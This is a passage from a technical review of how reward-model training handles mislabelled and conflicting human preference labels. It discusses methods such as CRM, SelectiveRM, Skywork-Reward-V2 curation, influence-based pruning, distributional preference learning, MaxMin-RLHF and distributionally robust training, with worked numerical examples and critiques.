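| 0% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% | 62.8% | 68.2% |

The paper's main reported gain is CRM's 9.9-point lead on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. But CRM led by 11.1 points there with no labels flipped, and on HH-RLHF's own test, flipping 40% of labels cut its lead from 4.3 points to 1.1. So CRM produces a more accurate reward model in general, perhaps because it removes mistakes already in the data, but it is only somewhat more tolerant of added noise. The comparison also slightly favored CRM, since Zhang and colleagues trained two models and kept the one that did better on a held-out set. With 40% of labels flipped,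 models trained with the smoothed and corrected losses scored slightly lower on average than those trained with the plain loss.

The second model seems to matter. With 40% of labels flipped, a single model that filtered by its own loss reached only 67.6% on RewardBench, lower than a model that used the easy-to-hard order without a filter. Removing the ordering from the full method lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.6 points. Still, two models with the same pretrained base and data will share many errors, as members of an ensemble do, and neither can correct an error that both make.

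### Leaving out ratings that don't fit their neighbours

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checks each label against the model's predictions for similar responses. Like CleanRM, it learns from good-or-bad ratings of single responses. The cost of matching the rating of response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ is

$$C_{ij}=\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

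Here $z$ is a fixed numerical representation of a response, $r_i$ is the rating, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ is the loss between the two. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rating, however badly it fits, while partial optimal transport matches only a share $\kappa$ of the ratings and leaves out those that fit worst. The reward model then trains on the matched ratings, and the method repeats the matching as the predictions change.

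Suppose a bad answer has a mistaken rating of 1, and the model predicts 0.1 for it and for similar answers. With a squared loss, matching the rating to any of these predictions carries a penalty of at least 0.81. An unrelated answer might have a prediction of 0.9, but the penalty for that match is also large because the two answers are far apart. The correct ratings nearby have penalties of about 0.01 each, so the method leaves out the mistaken one first.

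The researchers flipped ratings in three public datasets and trained a small network on the representations from an existing reward model. The table gives $R^2$ on clean test ratings. Co-teaching is an older method in which two networks exchange low-loss examples, similar to CRM but without CRM's ordering. ILDE is the best of the methods compared with CRM.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
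|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM without the distance term | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Leaving ratings out accounts for most of the gain, and comparing neighbours adds a little more. Filtering modestly raised the HarmBench safety score of a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, from 0.727 to 0.745.

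SelectiveRM worked best when $\kappa$ was roughly one minus the error rate, so a developer has to know roughly what that rate is. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. Estimates of the rate can differ a lot. An automatic detector in the SelectiveRM paper flagged 39% of the 321,600 individual responses in HH-RLHF (two per pair), well above the earlier estimates of 10% to 25%. A response can beat a worse one without being good, so some of the flagged errors may come from turning comparisons into ratings.

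### Human checks and 26 million pairs

These filters all use information already in the noisy labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add new human judgements in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and use language models to extend them to a much larger dataset. They kept 26 million of the 40 million public preference pairs they collected.

In the first of the work's two stages, annotators verify a small set of pairs, and language models label a larger set that the reward model trains on. The researchers then test the model on the human-verified pairs and search the unverified data for similar ones. They retrieve eight pairs for each verified pair the model ranks wrongly, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, for each pair it ranks correctly with probability $p$. Language models label the new pairs with similar human-verified examples in the prompt, and the cycle runs eight times. A high loss on a verified pair therefore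 leads to more data of that kind, whereas CRM would skip the pair.

The second stage uses no new human labels. A pair can stay as it is if the best reward model from the first stage agrees with its existing label; otherwise, language models judge the pair. Another filter uses a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passes if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without further labelling.

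Liu and colleagues tested curation on an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs steadily improved the scores. Adding back discarded pairs with their labels flipped helped at every stage. In the final 8-billion-parameter models, the flipped pairs raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. On RM-Bench, they raised accuracy on hard pairs from 86.5% to 93.5% and on easy pairs from 97.0% to 97.6%, whereas sum-to-zero regularisation raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones.

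Much of the benefit came from careful human work. In a test on the first cycle, filtering with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1, and human curation raised it by 2.3. How the annotators worked also mattered a great deal:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
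| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Each row used a different subset of pairs, and the researchers had found that the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from ordinary annotation is within that range. Annotators who only read two responses and pick one may add little to a dataset that other people made in the same way.

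### Hard, rare and mislabelled pairs

A filter can look very accurate and still ruin the data on a rare type of prompt. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs with 20% of the labels wrong, and the reward model ranks every pair correctly except 200 of a rare type, which it ranks backwards. A developer then removes every pair whose label differs from the model's ranking.

| | Common pairs | Rare pairs |
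|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before filtering | 7,840 | 160 |
| Wrong labels before filtering | 1,960 | 40 |
| Correct labels after filtering | 7,840 | 0 |
| Wrong labels after filtering | 0 | 40 |

Of the 2,120 labels the filter removes, 92% are wrong, and 99.5% of the labels it keeps are right. But every label it keeps on the rare type is wrong. Flipping the labels instead of removing them would be worse, because it would leave 200 wrong labels on the rare type instead of 40. Only 2% of the pairs in a test set with the same mix of prompts would be rare, so better rankings on common pairs could easily mask the errors on rare ones.

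SelectiveRM has the same weakness, since it can discard a correct rating if the model misjudges the response and all similar responses. The paper proves that partial matching gives a tighter bound on the error against true ratings, but the bound covers only the responses the method keeps. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on correct ratings being more consistent with similar responses than wrong ratings are.

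Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that high-loss pairs are a mixture. They trained reward models on half-size subsets of the data and used each to train a policy. The policy from the high-loss subset lost more comparisons than it won on helpfulness (30.0% to 20.3%) but won more than it lost on harmlessness (34.0% to 20.0%). If most of the labels in that subset had been backwards, the policy should have done badly on both. The policy from the low-loss subset did much better, winning 40.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 64.3% on harmlessness, and it also beat the policy from the full dataset. In this dataset, the pairs that a filter would discard had some value but did more harm than good under the ordinary loss.

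Developers also commonly filter out pairs whose responses differ little in quality. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue for keeping these pairs but training on them differently. They used UltraFeedback, where language models had rated each response, and defined the margin as the difference in ratings. They trained a policy directly with DPO, without a separate reward model. Training on 5,000 small-margin pairs gave a worse policy than training on 5,000 large-margin pairs, which supports the usual practice of dropping small-margin pairs. Their method, MixDPO, instead trains on the larger-margin pairs with DPO, then fine-tunes the policy to imitate the preferred response in each of the 7,387 pairs with the smallest margins.

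With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. A rival method that drops difficult pairs reached 8.9%. However, MixDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both Arena-Hard measures, scoring 16.6% against 20.4% on one and 26.3% against 31.2% on the other. The AlpacaEval result also depended on how many pairs Pang and colleagues treated as difficult. It fell to 6.5% when they treated about a quarter of the pairs, by their count, as difficult, and to 3.8% when they treated half that way.

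This shows that small-margin pairs contain useful responses, but it is weak evidence about their labels. Imitation doesn't use the rejected response, so if both responses are about equally good, the policy can learn from either one, even if the label is random. A reward model learns from the comparison between the two responses, so it can't benefit in the same way. Wu's finding that flipped labels on close pairs badly damage a reward model is more relevant, because it suggests that correct labels on those pairs are worth having.

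Filtering also affects the size of reward gaps. If 70% of people prefer response A and a filter removes the labels that contradict the model, the remaining labels all favor A. The best-fitting gap is then unbounded, whereas with all the labels it would be 0.85. Accuracy would not reveal this, because A still ranks first.

### Judging a pair by its effect on a target

Loss measures how much a pair surprises the model. Influence measures whether training on the pair helps the model elsewhere, which could in principle separate a hard pair from a wrong one. If $z_i$ is a training pair and $z_j$ a validation pair, the standard estimate is

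$$I(z_i,z_j)=-\nabla L(z_j)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

The two gradients measure how each pair's loss changes with the model's parameters, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for that loss's curvature. A positive value means that giving $z_i$ more weight in training would raise the loss on $z_j$. A hard pair with a correct label can have a large loss and still have a negative influence, which means that giving it more weight would lower the loss on $z_j$.

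Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested influence-based pruning on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. They averaged each pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained. The best result was a 1.5% gain in accuracy on 1,000 test pairs after removing 10% of the data, but the gain was not statistically significant. They had also removed the original posts to save computation, so the reward model judged summaries without the text they summarised. This is a small, early test, but it gives little reason to expect large gains from a single round of pruning by influence.

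Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep all the pairs and learn a weight for each. The developer supplies a small, carefully labelled target set, and the method looks for weights $w$ that minimise the loss on it:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;L_{\mathrm{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big)$$

Here $\theta(w)$ is the reward model trained with those weights. Every weight starts at 1. The method trains the model, calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the target loss, adjusts the weights and repeats. The reward model still trains on the Bradley–Terry loss.

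The main training set was 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for comparing language models. Weighting reduced the loss on held-out target pairs from 0.663 to 0.557 when the target was mathematics, science and coding questions. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing usable about this domain. The weighted model's loss is still fairly high, corresponding to a typical probability of about 57% for the labelled winner. Part of the improvement could come from better-sized reward gaps rather than better rankings, because the loss depends on both.

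Weighting reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of the methods that keep only the most useful pairs. When these selection methods kept only a small share of the data, the preferred responses they selected tended to be longer. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model then learned length as a shortcut, which would explain why its loss rose so sharply. A filter meant to remove bad labels can therefore make a spurious feature stronger than it was in the full dataset.

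Weighting also helped with poor data. In almost all cases, it undid the harm from adding comparisons from suspected bots. An unweighted mixture of 110,000 labels from a language model and 45,000 human labels did no better than the human labels alone, but the weighted mixture did best.

It is less clear whether the method finds individual wrong labels. A simpler version takes numerical representations of the prompt and the two responses, adds them up using learned coefficients, and converts the sum into a positive weight for the pair. This formula can give more weight to certain subjects or styles, but it cannot directly measure whether an answer fits its question. Yet it did about as well as learning a separate weight for every pair. Much of the gain on science and coding questions may therefore come from choosing relevant pairs.

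The target set also determines which rare cases keep their weight, because a hard pair is kept if it helps on the target. Even a correctly labelled pair loses weight if the target contains nothing similar. The main experiments test each reward model on the kind of data it was weighted towards, so they don't show how well a model weighted towards science questions would judge a conversation about grief.

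## Disagreement between people that is not error

Corrected losses and filters reduce the influence of labels that contradict the majority or the model. This brings the reward closer to what people want if those labels are mistakes, but it removes some people's preferences from the reward if the labels come from people who want something else.

### What one score does to a divided population

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer B, and every label is correct. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss then produces a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of A. If a developer assumes that 30% of labels are wrong and uses the unbiased corrected loss, they fit the model to a 75/25 split, and the gap grows to 1.10.

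The policy amplifies the difference. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the optimal policy writes B 12% of the time when the reward gap is 0.41, and 0.4% of the time when it is 1.10. Raheja and Pochhi describe the extreme case, in which a policy without a KL penalty writes only the highest-scoring response, so the minority's choice disappears.

Estimating the error rate from annotator agreement makes this worse. Two people chosen at random agree on this pair 52% of the time, and converting that agreement rate into an error rate gives 40%. The corrected loss then treats the whole minority as mistaken and puts no limit on the reward gap, and the same happens with any split.

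A yes-or-no label also leaves out how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If these users are 80% of the total, the reward model scores leaving the grant out 1.39 higher than including it. If including it made the answer worth 1 unit less to each wealthier student and 10 units more to each poorer one, the average user would be 1.2 units better off, but the labels can't show this.

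### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the standard the annotator applied. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on labels from mixed hidden contexts ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to another option.

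Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, with C's score set to zero.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The model ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. Its ranking agrees with 67% of the labels, while a ranking with A first would agree with 73%. So when people disagree, minimising the loss can lower held-out accuracy.

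The Borda count can reject an option that beats every other head-to-head, as A does here, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known fault. But nobody ranks B last and 40% of people rank A last, so B may still be the better compromise. The same review argues that every training objective contains some rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not the developer chose it. Training a policy without a reward model doesn't avoid this, since DPO also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

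The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. The last assumption matters a lot. In this example, A ranks first if A is compared with B more than twice as often as either is compared with C. Filtering and reweighting change these proportions, so they can change which option ranks first without correcting any labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators have a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of the people who favour A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls below 60% and A wins. Those labels would be wrong, but the errors would be deliberate and would all favour A.

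### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

A developer who wants to treat groups differently first has to find them. If half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, everyone's second choice is B. If half of another population ranks them B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B, everyone's second choice is A. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can show which response is the compromise. Asking each person to rank all three would show it.

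Raheja and Pochhi report a general version of this result. When annotators differ, a finite dataset of only pairwise choices can't identify the underlying distribution of preferences. To identify it, developers need rankings of at least three responses.

A more modest aim is to measure how much people differ, and two labels from the same person are enough for that. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a broad class of standard estimators can't recover the variance in people's reward gaps from anonymous labels, but that pairs of labels from the same annotator make it possible. A simple case shows why. Let $p_u$ be the probability that person $u$ chooses A, and suppose each person's answers are independent. The rate at which people agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which they agree with others by

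$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_u)$$

If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, people agree with themselves 100% of the time when they judge the same pair again, and with others 52% of the time. If everyone prefers A but mistakenly chooses B 40% of the time, both rates are 52%. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases, but they can be distinguished by having the same people label the pair more than once.

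Repeated labels don't always reveal whether annotators have a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers people who have no preference but must pick a side. A 60/40 split between answers A and B could mean that 40% of people prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% choose at random. The paper shows that anonymous binary labels can't separate stable disagreement from such forced choices. It also notes that even persistent disagreement need not reflect different values. An indifferent annotator who always clicks the longer answer would look perfectly consistent. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would help.

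People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so response times also carry information about preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. Under this model, choices and response times together reveal the population's average preference, but choices alone do not. The result assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so an annotator who decides slowly out of caution could be mistaken for one with weak preferences.

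### Score distributions and mixtures of reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a distribution of possible scores for each response. If these distributions are normal, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

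where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a response has a mean of 1, and its two opponents have means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. If the response is uncontroversial, also with a standard deviation of 0.5, it wins 92% of comparisons with the weaker opponent and 8% with the stronger one. If it is divisive, with a standard deviation of 3, it wins 63% and 37%. The model can therefore recognise a divisive response by results that stay near 50% against weak and strong opponents alike. Random labelling errors also pull results towards 50%, however, so a wide distribution is a warning of some hidden context and doesn't say which kind.

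"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tests reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. On HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two standards without being told which standard each label reflected. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Penalizing responses with a wide distribution of scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred the jailbroken response. But the same penalty would lower the score of any answer people disagree about, including one that a minority needs.

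A mixture keeps several reward models, one for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a pooled model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Suppose one group makes up 60% of the population, and 90% of its members prefer response A, as do 10% of everyone else. The pooled share is 58%, which gives a reward gap of 0.32, while the groups' own gaps are 2.20 and −2.20. A single model can agree with at most 58% of the labels on this pair, but two models can agree with 90% if each annotator's group is known. Separate models can therefore be much more accurate, provided that the developer knows which group the user belongs to.

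When the groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues learn them with expectation-maximisation. This standard procedure alternates between working out which reward model best explains each set of labels and refitting the models to match. They then train one policy for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

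Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The paper motivates this rule with an experiment on film reviews, in which a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

The paper also proves what it calls an impossibility result, which sets a minimum on how much worse a single-reward policy serves a group than a policy made for that group. This minimum rises as the group gets smaller or more distinctive. But if two groups' best policies differ, no single policy can be best for both, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces. The theorem is a reason not to expect one policy to suit everyone, but it doesn't show that the worst-off group's preferences should decide which policy to use.

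The max-min rule can make most people much worse off to help a small group slightly. Suppose response X is worth 0.90 to 95% of people and 0.40 to the rest, while response Y is worth 0.50 to the majority and 0.45 to the rest. The rule picks Y, which gives the small group 0.05 more and everyone else 0.40 less. The rule also requires the groups' reward models to share a scale, as taking the minimum score in an ensemble does, so developers have to set one by some convention, such as measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

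In some mixture models, the components don't represent different people. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four "experts" inside a reward model for robots to cope with conflicting labels from crowdsourced annotators. A small network weights the experts according to the robot's movement. The method had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. But the weights don't depend on the annotator, so each movement still gets one score. If two people disagree about the same pair, the model still has to average their preferences. Its gains must come from fitting different kinds of movement better.

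### Reward models for particular countries

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven countries, using PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their conversations with language models. Each country's model starts from the same "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data.

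Their method, SCPO, changes the training data in two ways. It drops pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's label, so that training concentrates on what is distinctive. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

$$\min\left(e^{\left(r_{\mathrm{glo}}(y^+)-r_{\mathrm{glo}}(y^-)\right)/t},\;1\right)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the global model's score and $t$ is a constant near 1. With $t$ at 1, a label that contradicts a global gap of 2 counts 14% as much as an ordinary label, and one that contradicts a gap of 4 counts 2% as much.

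The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven countries, for all test pairs and for the pairs that the global model ranks differently from each country's annotators.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs where the global model differs |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only differing pairs | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
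| Filtered and weighted, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on pairs where the country and the global model disagreed raised accuracy on such pairs to 63.0% but pushed overall accuracy below chance. These averages imply that the model was right on only about 35% of the pairs where the two agreed, so it had mostly learned to contradict the global model. The tuned version avoided this with a looser filter that also keeps pairs where the global model agrees only weakly. It gained 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning while using about 58% of the data. With a newer global model of 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning gained only 0.3 points over no fine-tuning, and the best version of SCPO gained 0.5.

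The weights show how hard it is to remove errors while keeping disagreement. Oh and colleagues argue that a strong contradiction is more likely to be a mistake or an outlier than a cultural difference. Many noise filters rely on this reasoning, which gives the least weight to the preferences on which a country differs most from the global model. They also warn against treating the differing pairs as a measure of authentic culture. These make up about 41% of the test pairs, and many may be the global model's own errors or ratings that the same person would not repeat.

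### Whether stated preferences are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for prompts, the figure was 36%, though the prompts there were less alike.

They then examined 44 large differences in PRISM where the prompt, response and model were exactly the same.

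| Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about a celebrity as a role model rated 87 and 54 |
| Failure of the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer about a political leader's character rated 63 and 85 |

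These proportions apply only to ratings that had already changed a lot, so they don't mean that 2% of all preferences are real. The researchers sorted the cases by judging the content, so another reader might sort some differently.

Wording also affected the ratings. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two phrasings. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in the other.

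Ratings may exaggerate the problem for reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. A person who scores everything lower on a bad day can still rank two responses the same way. But consistency checks cannot detect conflict that arises because annotators interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Their labels would look like a stable difference in values, even though clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

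### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice between responses can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

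The year of Malaysia's independence is an example of such disagreement. Some people may answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are defensible, and a procedure that keeps only the most popular one loses the other.

The 79% figure shows that more than one answer often has majority support, but it isn't evidence of shared cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had done so independently and at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had several majority-supported responses. The written justifications are better evidence, because in the examples Chua and colleagues print, participants gave coherent reasons for accepting the less popular answer.

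A reward model can give two equally acceptable answers equal scores, so it doesn't have to discard one of them. An acceptable answer is lost when forced choices turn a slight preference into a gap in scores and policy training then magnifies that gap. Acceptability ratings would help, because a 60/40 split in favor of answer A matters much less if everyone accepts both answers than if the other 40% find A unacceptable.

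### Treating conflict as noise or keeping it

The case for treating conflict as noise depends on how often people contradict themselves. Agreement between people was about 63% in HH-RLHF, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their own choices. If both rates applied to the same task, people's own inconsistency would explain most of the conflict. But the rates come from different tasks, and the second comes from a small sample, so they are only weak evidence for this.

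Dividing the data also leaves fewer comparisons for each group. Ten groups with equal shares of 10,000 comparisons would have 1,000 each, and Gao and colleagues found that fewer than about 2,000 gave results little better than chance. Starting from a global model reduces this problem but, as SCPO's results show, may leave little to gain. Some minority preferences are harmful, and a developer might not want to serve them even if they are sincere.

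One argument for preserving disagreement in preference data is that treating it as noise gives a reward model the wrong target when people really do have different preferences. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only estimates that wrong target more precisely. The resulting errors affect the same people each time, whereas random mistakes affect everyone. A single model trained on everyone's pooled labels also can't be more accurate than the split in those labels allows, however well it is trained.

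Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could handle all of these cases. They reply that the cases need different treatment: giving less weight to labels from people with no preference, writing better instructions to address misunderstandings, and using methods that represent real disagreement. This is a good reason not to apply one policy to a whole dataset. Subject matter isn't enough to determine the policy either, because people are most likely to disagree sincerely on value-laden questions but also often form their opinions on those questions on the spot.

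Repeated labels from the same people are the most useful evidence for telling error from disagreement. A developer could estimate the error rate for a corrected loss from how often people contradict themselves, without correcting for the remaining disagreement. In the 60/40 example with stable preferences, that rate would be zero and the reward gap would stay at 0.41. Few public datasets contain such repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether acting on such checks improves a reward model.

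### The trilemma of representativeness, tractability and robustness

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) turn this conflict into an impossibility claim in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They imagine annotators in San Francisco who find a direct answer helpful and annotators in Tokyo who find it impolite. Including both groups makes the labels conflict, and regularising the model against the conflict pulls it back to the majority's view. According to their "alignment trilemma", no RLHF system can achieve all of the following:

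- **Representativeness:** the estimated value of the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true average value to the population.
- **Tractability:** the data and computation required grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- **Robustness:** when someone draws a disturbance at random, such as an attack or a distribution shift, the policy's average value stays above a minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$.

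They claim to have proved that achieving the first and third together takes a number of operations that grows as $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context, but the paper does not include a proof.

Its definitions don't support the claim. Representativeness concerns only an average, so a policy that serves 60% of people very well and fails the other 40% meets it if the developer estimates the average correctly. Estimating an average isn't exponentially hard either. If values lie between 0 and 1, a survey of about 18,000 randomly chosen people gives one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. The obstacle is that developers can't determine average values from comparisons alone, even with more computation, as the work on anonymous labels shows.

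The definition of robustness is also weaker than the worst-case protection the paper discusses. It concerns random disturbances, so about 3,000 random tests without a failure would support a $\delta$ of 0.001. If the minimum value is low enough, a policy that gives every prompt the same polite refusal satisfies the definition without needing exponential resources. The printed lower bound also divides by $n$, which the paper elsewhere uses for the size of the population, so the required resources would fall as the population grows.

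The empirical premises are also weak. Sahoo and colleagues state that developers collect only 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but HH-RLHF alone has 160,800 training pairs. They also state, without experimental evidence, that corrupting about 5% of annotations makes robustness collapse. Reward models have kept most of their rankings with 20% or 30% of labels flipped at random, although a deliberate attack could do more harm with fewer labels. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources required and that they have no empirical validation.

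The exponential cost depends on the assumption that nothing learned about one context helps with another. Collecting separate labels for San Francisco and Tokyo would double the cost of the data, and doing so for 180 countries would multiply it by 180, but twenty yes-or-no traits define about a million combinations, too many to label separately. Reward models can reuse what they learn across contexts, because people who differ in one trait still agree about many answers. SCPO's country models start from that shared knowledge. Tolerating noise does conflict with representing minorities, but the paper doesn't show that the conflict is insurmountable.

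## Why worst-case training and noise tolerance conflict

A developer who gives less weight to labels that contradict the reward model can lose correct labels on rare kinds of prompt, as well as minority preferences. The model has to learn from those correct labels to stay accurate under distribution shift. Worst-case training, also called distributionally robust optimisation, increases their weight, while many methods for tolerating noise reduce it.

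### Training for the least favourable data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the preference pairs. Worst-case training minimises the highest average that any permitted reweighting of the pairs can produce:

$$\min_r\;\max_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\rho$ is the radius, which limits how far the weights may move. A radius of zero gives ordinary training.

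Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović train reward models this way in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). They mainly use total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights, so $\rho$ is the share of the total weight that can move. The loss rises most when this weight moves from the pairs with the lowest loss to the single pair with the highest. In a batch of 64 pairs with $\rho = 0.2$, the highest-loss pair's share rises from 1.6% to 21.6%, while the lowest-loss fifth of the batch loses all its weight.

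They trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, for two passes over 400,000 pairs from the public Unified-Feedback dataset. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs, with standard errors for the overall average.

| Radius | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% ± 0.1 |
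| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% ± 8.7 |

Average accuracy peaked at a radius of 0.2, but the gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points and Chat Hard fell by 2.5. The fall is the clearer result because Chat Hard scores varied much less between runs. The paper also reports a gain of 23.4 points on one subset of the reasoning questions, but that figure comes from a single run at a radius of 0.4, where the average Reasoning score over five runs was 14.7 points below the standard model's.

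A radius of 0.2 covers only modest shifts. If one type of prompt makes up 10% of the training data, this radius allows its share to rise to 30%. Covering a deployment with only that type of prompt would require a radius of 0.9, far beyond the point where accuracy collapsed.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the very wide range of shifts that a large radius allows. They added no label noise, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from wrong labels. But public preference data contain many wrong labels, and these tend to have high losses, so they would receive much of the weight that worst-case training moves.

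### One surprising pair among ten

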